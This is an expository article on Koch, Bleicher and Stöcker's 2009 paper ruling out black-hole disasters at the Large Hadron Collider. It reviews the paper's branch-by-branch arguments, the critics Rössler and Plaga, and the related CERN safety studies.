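# Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker's 2009 paper excluding black-hole disasters at the Large Hadron Collider

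## The fear of black holes at the collider and the physics behind it

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine, and designed it for up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV) per collision. Physicists also use this unit for mass, and a proton has a mass of about 0.001 TeV. Before the first collisions in November 2009, some theorists suggested that the machine might produce black holes far smaller than an atom. A few critics warned that one of these could settle inside the Earth and consume it.

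In *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2009) listed the ways a black hole created at the collider might behave, including ways that accepted theory forbids, and argued that none of them endangers the Earth.

### Gravity, extra dimensions and evaporation

Any mass becomes a black hole if it fits inside a small enough radius. The surface at that radius is the horizon, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light. Under ordinary gravity, the horizon for the full energy of an LHC collision would have a radius of about 4 × 10^-50 metres, some 10^34 times smaller than a proton. No accelerator can squeeze energy into a space that small. Gravity between single particles becomes as strong as the other forces only at the Planck mass, about 10^16 TeV, which is nearly 10^15 times the energy of an LHC collision.

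Those figures assume that space has three dimensions at every scale. In 1998 the physicists Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed that it has more. In their model the additional dimensions curl up on a small radius R, and matter and light stay confined to the familiar three. Gravity alone spreads into all of them. Over distances larger than R it therefore looks diluted, while closer in it strengthens much faster than Newton's law allows. Koch and colleagues give the relation as

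m_Planck^2 = M_f^(d+2) R^d

Here d is the number of extra dimensions and M_f is the fundamental mass, the energy at which gravity becomes strong. The formula uses units in which length is the inverse of energy. The Planck mass on the left is very large because the gravity we measure is weak. If R is large enough, the right-hand side can match the left with a modest M_f, which could be as low as 1 TeV.

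The radius R of the extra dimensions depends on their number, d. With M_f at 1 TeV, a single extra dimension would need a radius of about 2 × 10^13 metres, more than a hundred times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and astronomers would have noticed its effect on gravity. Two would need a radius of about 2 millimetres, and six only about 4 × 10^-14 metres. Koch and colleagues mention that laboratory tests confirm ordinary three-dimensional gravity down to the micrometre scale, so the simplest versions of the model remain possible only with the higher values of d. The idea was attractive because it explained why gravity is so much weaker than the other forces, but no experiment had found an extra dimension.

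If M_f is near 1 TeV, the LHC can make mini black holes with masses between about 1 and 14 TeV. For the lightest of these, the formula for the horizon in extra dimensions gives a radius between 5 and 8 × 10^-19 metres, roughly a thousandth of a proton's radius or less. Theorists estimated the production rate by treating the black hole as a disc of its horizon radius that the colliding particles have to hit. Some physicists disputed the estimate, while others refined it and found that the corrections changed little.

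Such an object would grow only if it absorbed mass faster than it lost it. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation at a temperature inversely proportional to their radius, so a black hole with the mass of a star is extremely cold, while a mini black hole is extremely hot. Each emission takes about as long as light needs to cross the hole, on the order of 10^-27 seconds, and a few emissions would use up the whole mass. *Quantum Black Holes*, a Scientific American article for lay readers published before the LHC started up, therefore described the collider's black holes as short-lived and harmless.

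Hawking radiation shrinks a black hole, while accretion makes it grow by absorbing the matter around it. A mini black hole exerts almost no pull at everyday distances, so at first it gains mass mainly by running into particles in its path. It could threaten the Earth only if accretion added mass faster than Hawking radiation removed it for a long time. Most theorists thought that impossible, but in 2008 nobody had observed Hawking radiation from any black hole, so a reassurance based on it alone relied on an untested calculation.

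### The cosmic-ray argument

Another argument for the LHC's safety does not depend on Hawking radiation. Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, strike the Earth, the Sun and every other astronomical body. Koch and colleagues put the highest centre-of-mass energy of these collisions at 400 TeV, compared with 14 TeV at the LHC. If such collisions produced black holes that could consume a planet, the Earth and the Sun would not have survived this long.

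The Earth's survival under cosmic rays does not directly show that slow black holes from the LHC would be harmless. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is practically at rest, so whatever the collision produces carries the ray's momentum. Koch and colleagues calculate that a 1 TeV black hole made this way has a kinetic energy of at least 500 TeV. It would move only about two millionths slower than light and could pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second. At the LHC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel. A few of the products might therefore move more slowly than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and remain bound to the Earth.

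The gap in the cosmic-ray argument is much smaller for charged black holes. A fast charged particle loses energy to the electrons it passes, so a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray might stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and the argument would apply again. The gap remains for black holes that lose their charge, a process called neutralisation. One proposed route is the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles and the hole absorbs one of each pair. A mini black hole would therefore be a concern only if it lost its charge and did not evaporate. For that case, the safety studies of 2008 considered denser targets than the Earth, mainly white dwarfs, which are remnants of stars like the Sun and have the mass of a star in a body the size of the Earth.

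### Two earlier reviews

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had faced a similar scare in 1999 over its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. The laboratory's director convened a committee. Its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covered black holes, a collapse of the vacuum into a lower-energy state, and strangelets, hypothetical lumps of quark matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

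Jaffe and colleagues treated black holes briefly, using two measures of the strength of gravity in a collision, each of which approaches 1 when gravity becomes strong. They arrived at 10^-22 for classical effects and 10^-34 for quantum ones. (The mass and radius they list give something nearer 10^-33 for the first, so their error is on the cautious side.) They called values close to 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Both estimates assume that Newton's constant keeps its measured value down to the smallest distances, which leaves out extra dimensions, although the 1998 proposal was already in print. The omission hardly mattered for RHIC, whose collisions deliver about 0.2 TeV per pair of nucleons, well under a 1 TeV threshold, but it did matter for the LHC. Jaffe and colleagues themselves thought that black holes should be reviewed whenever a new machine opened a new range of energy.

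They also faced the speed problem, with strangelets. By their count, iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon's surface some 10^28 times at the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. But they conceded that one could avoid this bound by making sufficiently contrived assumptions, such as that strangelets emerge at rest relative to the collision. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would then hit the Moon's material at high speed and might break apart before it could do harm. They therefore rested their case on basic physics and treated the cosmic-ray evidence as support. "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions," they wrote. That position is reasonable, but it does little to reassure a reader who worries that the physics might be wrong.

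CERN commissioned its own review for the LHC, and the 2003 study group, which CERN's *The safety of the LHC* describes as independent scientists, found no conceivable threat. The group relied on Hawking radiation in its assessment of black holes, so it did not examine in detail a black hole that fails to evaporate and moves slowly enough to remain on Earth. Giddings and Mangano examined that case in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* in June 2008. CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), five physicists charged with updating the 2003 review, reported the same month.

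### The alarm of 2008

By then Otto Rössler (1940–2026), a biochemist at the University of Tübingen who had made his name in chaos theory, was publicly voicing this fear. In January 2008 he spoke on a panel at transmediale, a Berlin art festival. The festival's announcement, *The Paradox of the Big Bang* (2008), gave his estimate that a black hole would need about 50 months to destroy the planet, and attributed an estimate of 50 million years to other scientists.

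Rössler set out his reasoning in "Seven Reasons for Demanding an LHC Safety Conference", which accompanies an interview from that August, Science 2.0's *Professor Rossler Takes On The LHC*. He argued that black holes cannot evaporate because, on his new reading of the Schwarzschild metric (the standard description of space and time around a spherical mass), the horizon is effectively infinitely far away. He also argued that they carry no charge and that they grow exponentially inside the Earth, by what he called the "mini-quasar principle", whereas other estimates assumed linear growth. Rössler (2011), in *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*, described the mechanism as an "electro-gravitational engine" that would within a few years shrink the Earth to 2 centimetres, roughly the diameter of a black hole with the Earth's mass.

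Exponential growth from 1 TeV to the mass of the Earth takes about 160 doublings, so 50 months means one doubling every nine or ten days. Neither text contains an equation that would yield such a rate. Rössler's other numbers imply much slower growth. To explain why white dwarfs survive, he supposed that a fast mini black hole undergoes no more than about 0.1 collisions on a passage through the Earth, and that it needs about 14,000 collisions with quarks to double its mass. A trapped hole that grew only by collisions at that rate would take about five years to double for the first time. The 50-month figure therefore depends entirely on the mini-quasar mechanism, which he named but did not derive in either text.

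He was right that the cosmic-ray argument had a gap. He wrote that only man-made holes would be slow enough to stay in the Earth, and CERN's physicists accepted that the difference in speed needed an answer. He answered the evidence from neutron stars, which are even denser than white dwarfs, by arguing that their superfluid matter lets fast black holes pass through without slowing down. He presented this as a prediction that still needed confirmation.

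Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam, answered Rössler in *Comments from Prof. Dr. Hermann Nicolai*. His main objection is to the claim that an infinite distance to the horizon prevents a black hole from radiating. In the time coordinate of a faraway observer, a falling object does take forever to reach the horizon, which is a standard textbook result. But that is a feature of the coordinate, and whether a black hole radiates cannot depend on the choice of coordinates. Nicolai added that Max Abraham's theory of gravity, on which Rössler partly drew, had failed by 1915. It gives the wrong shift for Mercury's orbit and no bending of starlight. Finally, he argued that if the infinite distance prevented a hole from radiating, it would also prevent one from forming in a finite time, so the LHC could not make any.

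Another rebuttal, *Commentary on two papers by O.E. Roessler on black holes*, makes the coordinate objection in terms of proper time, the time shown by a clock travelling with an object. The delay is finite in proper time, so it does not prevent Hawking radiation.

These replies refute Rössler's argument that black holes never evaporate. They do not prove that Hawking radiation exists, so someone who doubted it on other grounds would still have wanted an estimate of how fast a stable black hole would grow. Nicolai's comments do not include one.

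The Komitee für Elementarteilchenphysik (KET), which represents Germany's particle physicists, entered the dispute on 1 August with a press release, *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008). It dismissed Rössler's theses as inconsistent and already refuted by measurement, and referred readers to a longer statement with remarks on the gravitational physics by Nicolai and a fellow specialist, Domenico Giulini. KET said Rössler had applied formulas from general relativity in ways that contradict experiment. The release also gave a simple version of the cosmic-ray argument: about 100,000 protons with at least the energy of an LHC collision reach the Earth every second, the Earth and the Sun still exist, and "therefore we can guarantee that the LHC is safe". This leaves out the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and those made at the collider, the one point on which Rössler had a case,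 though KET did cite Giddings and Mangano, who deal with it at length.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had already sued over Brookhaven's collider, and the Spanish science writer Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the LHC's start-up. The German parliament's research service covered the suit in a paper on the LHC. In August the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg refused a request for an emergency halt from a group that included Rössler. The Hawaii judge dismissed Wagner and Sancho's suit in September for lack of jurisdiction, and neither court ruled on the physics.

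The German physicist Rainer Plaga is the most important critic for Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker's paper. In an August 2008 preprint, he argued, on grounds separate from Rössler's, that a mini black hole might be dangerous if it radiated more weakly than Hawking's theory implies.

### The three authors

Benjamin Koch had trained in Frankfurt and held a post at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago. Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker worked in Frankfurt, and Stöcker also worked at GSI, the heavy-ion laboratory in Darmstadt that supported the research. All three had helped to raise the question through their earlier work. In 2002, Bleicher and Stöcker co-wrote papers on the production of black holes in colliders. All three had since published on remnants, the stable objects that might be left over if evaporation stops near the fundamental mass. The 2009 paper cites 26 works on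 long-lived final states of black holes, five of which list at least one of the three as an author.

They acknowledge that the idea of such a final state had added to public fears. They also say that they know of no scientific work in which a remnant stays stable at masses far above M_f, so the objects in their own papers were never candidates for consuming a planet. They did care whether the LHC made black holes. *Large extra dimensions and small black holes at the LHC* (Bleicher and Nicolini, 2010) still listed them among possible "outstanding experimental discoveries". A sceptic may hold that interest against them, but a reader can check their calculation without relying on their good faith.

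Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker posted the first version of their paper on 22 July 2008, about a month after Giddings and Mangano posted theirs, and revised it in September. In the revised text, they cite Plaga's August preprint, thank Mangano for his comments and acknowledge discussion with Plaga, but do not name Rössler. *Physics Letters B* published the paper in February 2009, nine months before the first collisions.

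## The paper's argument, branch by branch

Koch and colleagues list the ways a black hole might behave, without trying to settle which theory of black holes is right. The list assumes that extra dimensions lower M_f to about 1 TeV and that a collision at that energy forms a horizon. If either assumption is false, the collider makes no black holes.

The next cases in the list depend on how much energy a hole emits compared with how much it absorbs. In the hole's rest frame, E_em is the average energy it emits in a time t_em, and E_ac is the average energy it absorbs in a time t_ac.

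| Branch | Behaviour of the hole | Reason why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Emits energy faster than it absorbs it | It vanishes before it can grow |
| D1-A | Does not radiate and keeps its charge | Cosmic rays would long since have left such holes in the Sun |
| D1-B | Sheds its charge but does not otherwise radiate | White dwarfs would have caught such holes and would not have survived |
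| D2 | Radiates weakly, in particles with more energy than an electron's mass | Holes from cosmic rays would have stopped in ordinary bodies |
| D3 | Radiates weakly, in particles with less energy than that | The same |

The branches depend only on how fast a black hole gains and loses energy, so a hole that radiated by some new mechanism would still fall into one of them. This comparison of rates holds only for a given moment, though, and a hole might move from one branch to another as it grows.

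### Strong radiation: D0

This is the branch that most theorists expect, because it follows from Hawking's calculation. From the hole's temperature, (d + 1)/(4πR_H), where R_H is the radius of its horizon, and the time that one emission takes, about R_H/c, Koch and colleagues arrive at a rate of loss of

dM/dt ≈ −c (d + 1) / (4 R_H^2)

For a 10 TeV black hole, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker find that this rate exceeds the growth rate by at least thirty orders of magnitude, whatever the number of dimensions.

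Thirty orders of magnitude looks too high. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker take their growth rates from Giddings and Mangano, who let a slow black hole inside the Earth pull in atomic nuclei from well outside its horizon. At those rates, the hole loses mass faster than it gains it by a factor of about 10^19 for two extra dimensions and 10^25 for seven. Either margin is far more than the argument needs. The weak point of D0 is its reliance on Hawking radiation, which the other branches don't need.

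### A hole that keeps its charge: D1-A

A black hole that does not radiate absorbs the particles it meets, many of which are charged. Quarks carry charges of one or two thirds of an electron's. Koch and colleagues define an effective charge, the average of the hole's charge over time. If each particle changes the charge at random, the charge tends to grow with the square root of the number of particles absorbed. They also consider a less favourable case, in which the hole repeatedly gains a charge of 1/3 and loses it at the next step. If it is charged half the time, its effective charge is half of 1/3, or about 0.16. This minimum holds only if the hole takes at least as long to lose its charge as to absorb the next particle.

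Koch and colleagues then ask how much charge a fast hole needs to be stopped. The Bethe-Bloch formula gives the rate of energy loss, which rises with the square of the charge. They use the lowest loss rate on the formula's curve for the whole journey. The Earth then stops a 1 TeV hole made by a cosmic ray if its effective charge is above 0.4, and the Sun stops it above 0.04. The minimum charge of 0.16 is too small for the Earth to stop the hole but is four times the Sun's threshold. The Sun would therefore have been collecting such holes for billions of years without being destroyed.

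Those thresholds are for holes of about 1 TeV. The energy of a hole at production rises with the square of its mass, so a 14 TeV hole starts with nearly two hundred times as much energy. At the same loss rate, the Sun could stop it only if its effective charge were above about 0.56, and the heaviest holes would get through. Koch and colleagues mention briefly that the Sun's dense core and the creation of electron pairs raise the true stopping power at least a thousandfold. With that correction, the threshold at 14 TeV falls to about 0.02 and the argument works again. They present the correction as a bonus, but for heavy holes the argument depends on it. Giddings and Mangano, who include these effects from the start, find that the Sun stops holes of unit charge well beyond 100 TeV.

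### A hole that loses its charge: D1-B

In D1-B, the hardest branch, the black hole loses its charge almost at once, for instance by the Schwinger mechanism, but emits no Hawking radiation. Koch and colleagues call this scenario "highly doubtable" because no known mechanism would switch off one quantum effect and leave the other in place. Giddings and Mangano agree, but they point out a difference that a determined sceptic could use. The Schwinger mechanism operates in the field outside the horizon, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself.

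Without charge, a hole can slow down only through the matter it absorbs. In the worst case, which both papers call "perfect accretion", the hole keeps everything that it takes in and its momentum p stays the same. Its mass M rises, however, and its speed falls accordingly:

v = c p / √(M^2 + p^2)

A 1 TeV black hole produced by a cosmic ray starts with a momentum p of about 5 × 10^5 GeV. (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV, and these units leave out factors of c.) Once the hole's mass M is much larger than p, its speed is roughly p/M times the speed of light. A star catches the hole if the hole slows to below the star's escape velocity before coming out the other side.

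Koch and colleagues describe the growth with two equations, which they regard as opposite simplifications of the real process. In the first, the hole overlaps with a nucleon (a proton or neutron) and traps one of its quarks, and the strong force then drags in some of the rest:

dM/dx ≥ α π r_p^2 ρ

Here x is the distance travelled, ρ the density of the star, r_p the radius of a nucleon and α the fraction of each nucleon that the hole keeps. The equation holds only while the hole is much smaller than a nucleon, which for one extra dimension means a mass below 5 × 10^9 GeV.

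The following example is not in the paper but uses its formulas, with α = 1, a nucleon radius of 10^-15 metres and the mean density of each body. A 1 TeV hole that crosses the Earth along a diameter comes out with a mass of about 1.2 × 10^8 GeV. It has slowed from nearly the speed of light to about 1,300 kilometres per second, but it escapes because the Earth's escape velocity is only 11 kilometres per second. If it passes through the Sun instead, it reaches about 3.4 × 10^9 GeV, just inside the range of the equation, and slows to about 46 kilometres per second. The Sun captures it, because the escape velocity at the Sun's surface is 618 kilometres per second. The Sun would capture the hole with any α above roughly 0.08.

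If the Sun were the only evidence, I would not rely on it much, because a black hole about a thousandth as wide as a nucleon can usually pass through without touching a quark.

The average α would then be far below 1. The second equation covers that possibility by ignoring the strong force and letting the hole absorb only what meets its own surface:

dM/dx = ρ A(M), with A = 4π R_H^2

The surface A grows with the mass, as M^(2/(d+1)). With one extra dimension it is proportional to M, so the hole grows exponentially, but slowly. In matter as dense as the Earth, it has to travel about 125,000 kilometres, ten times the Earth's diameter, to grow by a factor of 2.7. Crossing the Sun, again at mean density, it grows about seventeenfold, but it would have to grow some 260,000-fold to be trapped there. A small red dwarf is much denser than the Sun. In one with an eighth of the Sun's mass, the hole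 would pass through about 10^12 grams of matter per square centimetre, and about 9 × 10^11 is enough to stop it.

With two or more extra dimensions, the hole's surface grows more slowly than its mass, and red dwarfs no longer suffice, but white dwarfs do. Their escape velocity is about 6,000 kilometres per second, so the hole does not have to slow down as much. To be captured, a hole of 1 TeV must pass through 5 × 10^12 grams of matter per square centimetre for d = 2, rising to 5 × 10^13 for d = 6. Giddings and Mangano estimate that a path along the diameter of a white dwarf of one solar mass contains 1.3 × 10^16 grams per square centimetre. Koch and colleagues do not rely on neutron stars in general, because their magnetic fields deflect and slow the cosmic rays that would have to make the holes.

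The second equation makes stopping a hole look easier than it is because it counts the hole's entire surface, while a particle in its path meets only a disc with a quarter of that area. Correcting this would eliminate the narrow margin for red dwarfs. White dwarfs would still have at least sixty times the matter needed, and they would also stop the holes if there were one extra dimension. The equation also leaves out the extra energy that matter carries in the frame of a fast hole, which Giddings and Mangano include. This omission partly offsets the first error. Heavier holes are a more serious difficulty because they start with more momentum. By Giddings and Mangano's figures, the heaviest holes would escape even massive white dwarfs if there were four or more extra dimensions.

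Those are also the cases in which a hole trapped in the Earth would grow very slowly. Koch and colleagues say the growth is harmless only for d > 6, citing Giddings and Mangano. The LSAG report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), gives the limit as "seven or more dimensions". Both the report and Giddings and Mangano include the three familiar dimensions of space and one of time in their count. The condition should therefore almost certainly read D > 6, counting all dimensions, or d of at least 3. The error is harmless because it led Koch and colleagues to test more cases than they had to.

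### How little could a hole absorb?

The first equation also allows for an α so small that a hole gains too little mass to stop, even in a white dwarf. Given Giddings and Mangano's figure for the matter in its path, the limit for a 1 TeV hole is about 10^-7. Below this value, Koch and colleagues turn to other arguments.

The paper also concludes that a hole which absorbs so little would take far too long to consume the Earth. But the first equation does not support that conclusion for every number of dimensions. At α = 10^-7 and a speed of one kilometre per second, a hole with one extra dimension reaches 5 × 10^9 GeV in about 160,000 years. It is then as large as a nucleon, and the equation no longer applies. With two extra dimensions, the hole reaches that point after some 230 million years, and with three, after 270 billion. Using the equation to follow the hole's growth to the mass of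 the Earth would mean extending it more than forty orders of magnitude in mass beyond its range.

A better reason to dismiss very small values of α is that the disc of a 1 TeV hole covers at least 2 × 10^-7 of a nucleon's cross-section, so a hole that absorbs everything it hits already has an α above the limit. Its α could be lower only if matter could strike its horizon without being absorbed, and then it would hardly be a black hole. The July version of the paper made the stronger claim that α must exceed 0.14, because the lightest particle the strong force allows as a product is the pion, which has a mass of about 140 MeV (0.14 GeV). Giddings and Mangano likewise expect a hole that captures a quark to take in around 100 MeV. But both figures apply only after a capture, and most passages through a nucleon would not lead to one.

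### Was the slowing argument new?

Giddings and Mangano had already included the effect of a growing mass on a hole's speed, which Koch and colleagues present as one of their own additions to the case. Section 5.2.1 of Giddings and Mangano's paper has separate equations for the change in a hole's momentum and in its mass as it crosses a star, which they combine to find how far it travels before it slows down. For perfect accretion, their formulas give the same picture, in which the hole's momentum stays constant and its mass rises until it is no longer moving near the speed of light. Koch and colleagues add a much shorter derivation, which a reader can check with a pocket calculator.

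### Weak radiation: D2 and D3

The last two branches concern holes that radiate, but not enough to stop growing. In D3, the simpler of the two, the energy of each emitted particle is less than the rest energy of an electron. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so the hole cannot radiate its charge away, and the reasoning of D1-A applies.

In D2 the hole can emit electrons, so it can neutralise itself. Koch and colleagues try to show that it does so too slowly to avoid being stopped. A growing hole absorbs energy faster than it emits it, and each emission costs at least the electron's mass, m_e. It follows that

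t_em / t_ac > m_e / E_ac

For the hole to fall under D1-A, the left-hand side must be about 1 or more, meaning that the hole sheds charge no faster than it absorbs particles. That would follow if E_ac were no larger than about m_e, so the argument needs an upper bound on the absorbed energy. In inequality (17), Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker insert a lower bound instead, which gives a maximum for m_e/E_ac but no minimum.

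At the lower bound, the ratio is about 0.3 for one extra dimension and 0.1 for six. If the hole swallows a whole nucleon, with a rest energy of 938 MeV, the ratio is 0.0005. Even that figure is too high, because E_ac refers to the hole's own frame, where a nucleon struck at full speed carries around 500 GeV, and this lowers the ratio to about one in a million.

The damage to D2 depends on how much energy the hole loses while it is charged. A hole with a charge of 1/3 for a fraction f of the time loses f/9 as much energy as one with a constant unit charge. At the lowest loss rate, f/9 must be at least about 0.0016 for the Sun to stop a 1 TeV hole. Values of 0.3 and 0.1 for f are large enough. A value of 0.0005 is too small by a factor of about thirty, which the thousandfold stronger stopping power mentioned under D1-A could make up. A value of one in a million is too small by a factor of more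 than ten thousand, and nothing in the paper makes up for it. As written, D2 therefore works for holes that absorb a little at a time but not for holes that take in whole nucleons.

Giddings and Mangano's treatment partly repairs the argument. They note that any energy a hole does not keep must leave as radiation and take momentum with it. A hole that keeps everything is therefore the hardest to stop, so a white dwarf that can stop a D1-B hole can also stop one that radiates weakly. But the white dwarf's survival is evidence against weakly radiating holes only if they would go on to destroy it, and radiation might prevent that.

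The faulty inequality in D2 matters because that is the branch where Koch and colleagues should have answered Plaga, the most prominent critic. They cite his work in connection with D1-B instead. Plaga replied in a footnote to *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) that if they took his paper to be about that case, "they erred". His holes do lose their charge almost at once, but they also emit weak Hawking radiation, so they belong in D2.

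### From the July preprint to the published paper

Koch and colleagues revised their paper a good deal between July and September 2008. In the July preprint, they estimated that a black hole in a world with one extra dimension would consume the Earth in 27 years. Observations had already ruled out a single extra dimension of the simple kind. The revised passage on growth inside the Earth omits this estimate.

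They also dropped an argument based on the distribution of speeds among the holes the collider would make. That argument could not have been enough on its own, because Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth might trap one or more holes over the life of the machine if the holes were lighter than about 7 TeV. In July they thought white dwarfs covered values of α down to 4 × 10^-5, and the revision extends this to 10^-7.

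Koch and colleagues wrote of "proofs" that rule out a disaster in the preprint, but changed the word to "arguments" in the revision and in the abstract published in *Physics Letters B*.

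## The larger safety studies, Plaga's objection and the collider's results

### Growth in the Earth and in white dwarfs

In a study of about ninety pages, Giddings and Mangano compared how long a stable, neutral black hole would take to consume the Earth with how long it would take to consume a white dwarf. Both times depend mainly on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which extra-dimensional gravity gives way to ordinary gravity.

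While a black hole trapped in the Earth is small, it captures single nuclei, whenever its pull exceeds the forces that hold them in place. Once its reach exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows in like a fluid, at the rate

dM/dt = π λ ρ c_s R_B^2

Here ρ is the density of the matter, c_s is the speed of sound in it, and λ is a number between about 3 and 18 that depends on the matter's compressibility. The Bondi radius, R_B, is roughly the distance within which the hole's gravity overcomes the pressure of the matter. Under ordinary gravity R_B is proportional to the hole's mass, so a small hole grows extremely slowly. Extra dimensions speed up the early growth, and the hole is bigger when the slow stage begins if the crossover radius is larger.

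For a crossover radius of 200 ångströms (an ångström is 10^-10 metres, about the size of an atom), the last stage takes more than 3 billion years, and the stage before it should take about as long. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so any radius below 200 ångströms is safe. For larger radii, Giddings and Mangano turn to white dwarfs, where the same growth is about 19,000 times faster. A trapped hole would consume a white dwarf within about 5 million years if the crossover radius were 15 ångströms, and sooner if it were larger. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so stable neutral holes cannot exist if the radius is above 15 ångströms. The two arguments overlap between 15 and 200 ångströms, so together they rule out danger at every radius.

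The times vary greatly with the number of extra dimensions:

| Extra dimensions (d) | Time to consume the Earth, at the fastest | Time to consume a dense star, on slow-growth assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly warped | 300,000 years | Decades (white dwarf) |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | About a thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 billion years | Up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
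| 4 or more | About 100 billion years | Up to 10 million years (neutron star) |

In a warped model, space curves along the extra dimension, so even one extra dimension can make gravity strong at 1 TeV without visibly changing Newton's law at larger distances.

### Worst-case assumptions

For the Earth, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumptions that make a black hole grow fastest: it swallows every captured nucleus whole, its charge never repels the next one, and rock flows towards it as freely as a liquid. For the stars, they assumed slow growth, few holes, and holes that are hard to stop.

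The number of holes depends on what cosmic rays consist of. A nucleus shares its energy among its protons and neutrons, so an iron nucleus, which has 56 of them, is much less likely to make a black hole than a single proton of the same energy. If all the rays were iron, production would fall by a factor of up to about 300. Even then, more than 5,000 holes would accumulate in a white dwarf in 10 million years. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano thought the growing evidence was against the all-iron case. But since 2010 the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found signs of heavier nuclei at the highest energies, so the all-iron calculation was worth doing.

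Magnetic fields are another obstacle, because a charged particle loses energy as its path curves in a field. If a white dwarf has a field of a million gauss, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis reaches the surface with at most about 3.6 million TeV, whereas the calculation uses rays of up to 100 million TeV. The limit rises steeply as the field weakens, so Giddings and Mangano used only white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. One of the eight they list, WD 1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass, a field below 30,000 gauss and an age of at least a billion years.

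The white dwarf must also stop the holes. With two extra dimensions, stopping a 14 TeV hole takes 6.5 × 10^15 grams of matter per square centimetre, half of what a white dwarf of one solar mass has along its diameter. With three, it takes 2.0 × 10^16 grams per square centimetre. A white dwarf of 1.1 solar masses has 2.1 × 10^16, which is barely enough, but one of 1.2 solar masses has nearly twice what is needed. The thin margin matters little, because with three extra dimensions a 14 TeV hole would take more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth.

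With four or more extra dimensions, the heaviest holes escape from white dwarfs, so only neutron stars can provide a test. Neutron stars have magnetic fields of at least 10^8 gauss, which keep out most of the cosmic rays that could make the holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. A cosmic ray may hit the companion and make a neutral hole there, which the field cannot deflect on its way to the neutron star. If a tenth of the rays were protons, about ten holes of 14 TeV would arrive in a billion years. This is the weakest of their bounds, and the Auger measurements weaken it further. But the Earth's safety does not depend on it, because in these cases a hole would take about 100 billion years to grow inside the Earth.

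### CERN's report and its review

CERN's LSAG report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, starts with a simpler argument for the general reader. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. For the Sun, which has a larger surface, the figure is a billion. Multiplying that by the number of stars in the visible universe gives about 10^31.

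These counts are much weaker evidence about neutral holes than about charged ones, which stop in ordinary matter. For neutral holes, the relevant number is the few thousand that a white dwarf would trap. LSAG acknowledges the difference in speed and relies on Giddings and Mangano for the growth rates, the stopping power of dense stars and how long a hole would take to destroy them. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, describes Giddings and Mangano's paper as the basis of LSAG's safety case.

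The president of CERN's Council then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of 20 outside scientists, for an independent opinion. According to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft, examined both the LSAG report and Giddings and Mangano's paper. CERN (2008) announced on 5 September that the panel had endorsed the approach and that the full committee agreed unanimously. 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, also gave Plaga critical comments on a draft of his objection.

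The three studies are not independent, so their agreement should not count as three separate confirmations. Mangano co-wrote the long paper and sat on LSAG, and Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker thank him for his comments on their work. A mistake in the growth rates or in white dwarf physics would therefore affect all three documents. The policy committee's panel provided a more independent check because it reviewed the underlying calculation as well as the report based on it.

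LSAG had reported before Koch and colleagues posted their preprint, so CERN's case did not draw on their work. Their paper contributed a growth equation based on the strong force and a short argument that covers charged, neutral and weakly radiating holes in one scheme. It also treated partial radiation as a separate case (branch D2), which the other two studies had not done, though its argument there is incomplete.

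### Plaga's radiating black hole

Plaga accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results but objected that they had considered only holes that evaporate at once and holes that do not radiate at all. His own scenario lies between the two, so he rejected Koch and colleagues' decision to place it in D1-B.

He built on a 2002 paper by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, *Can black holes and naked singularities be detected in accelerators?* The usual calculation treats a black hole as a heat bath, whose temperature does not change when it emits a particle. Casadio and Harms instead kept the total energy of the hole and its radiation fixed, an approach known as microcanonical. With one warped extra dimension, they obtained radiation very different from the usual result. Plaga writes its power as

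P = ħ c^6 M / (15360 π G^2 M_N^3)

M is the hole's mass, and M_N is a reference mass at which the formula matches Hawking's rate for an ordinary black hole. The hole radiates weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows, whereas in Hawking's theory a growing hole radiates less.

In Plaga's example, the warping has a length scale of 10^-7 metres and M_N is 190,000 kilograms. A black hole that has come to rest in the Earth grows to the size of an atom in 0.15 milliseconds and, about 2 milliseconds later, reaches a mass of about 1 kilogram. By then it radiates 5 × 10^16 watts. The pressure of this radiation holds back the surrounding matter, so the hole takes in only as much as it radiates away and stops growing.

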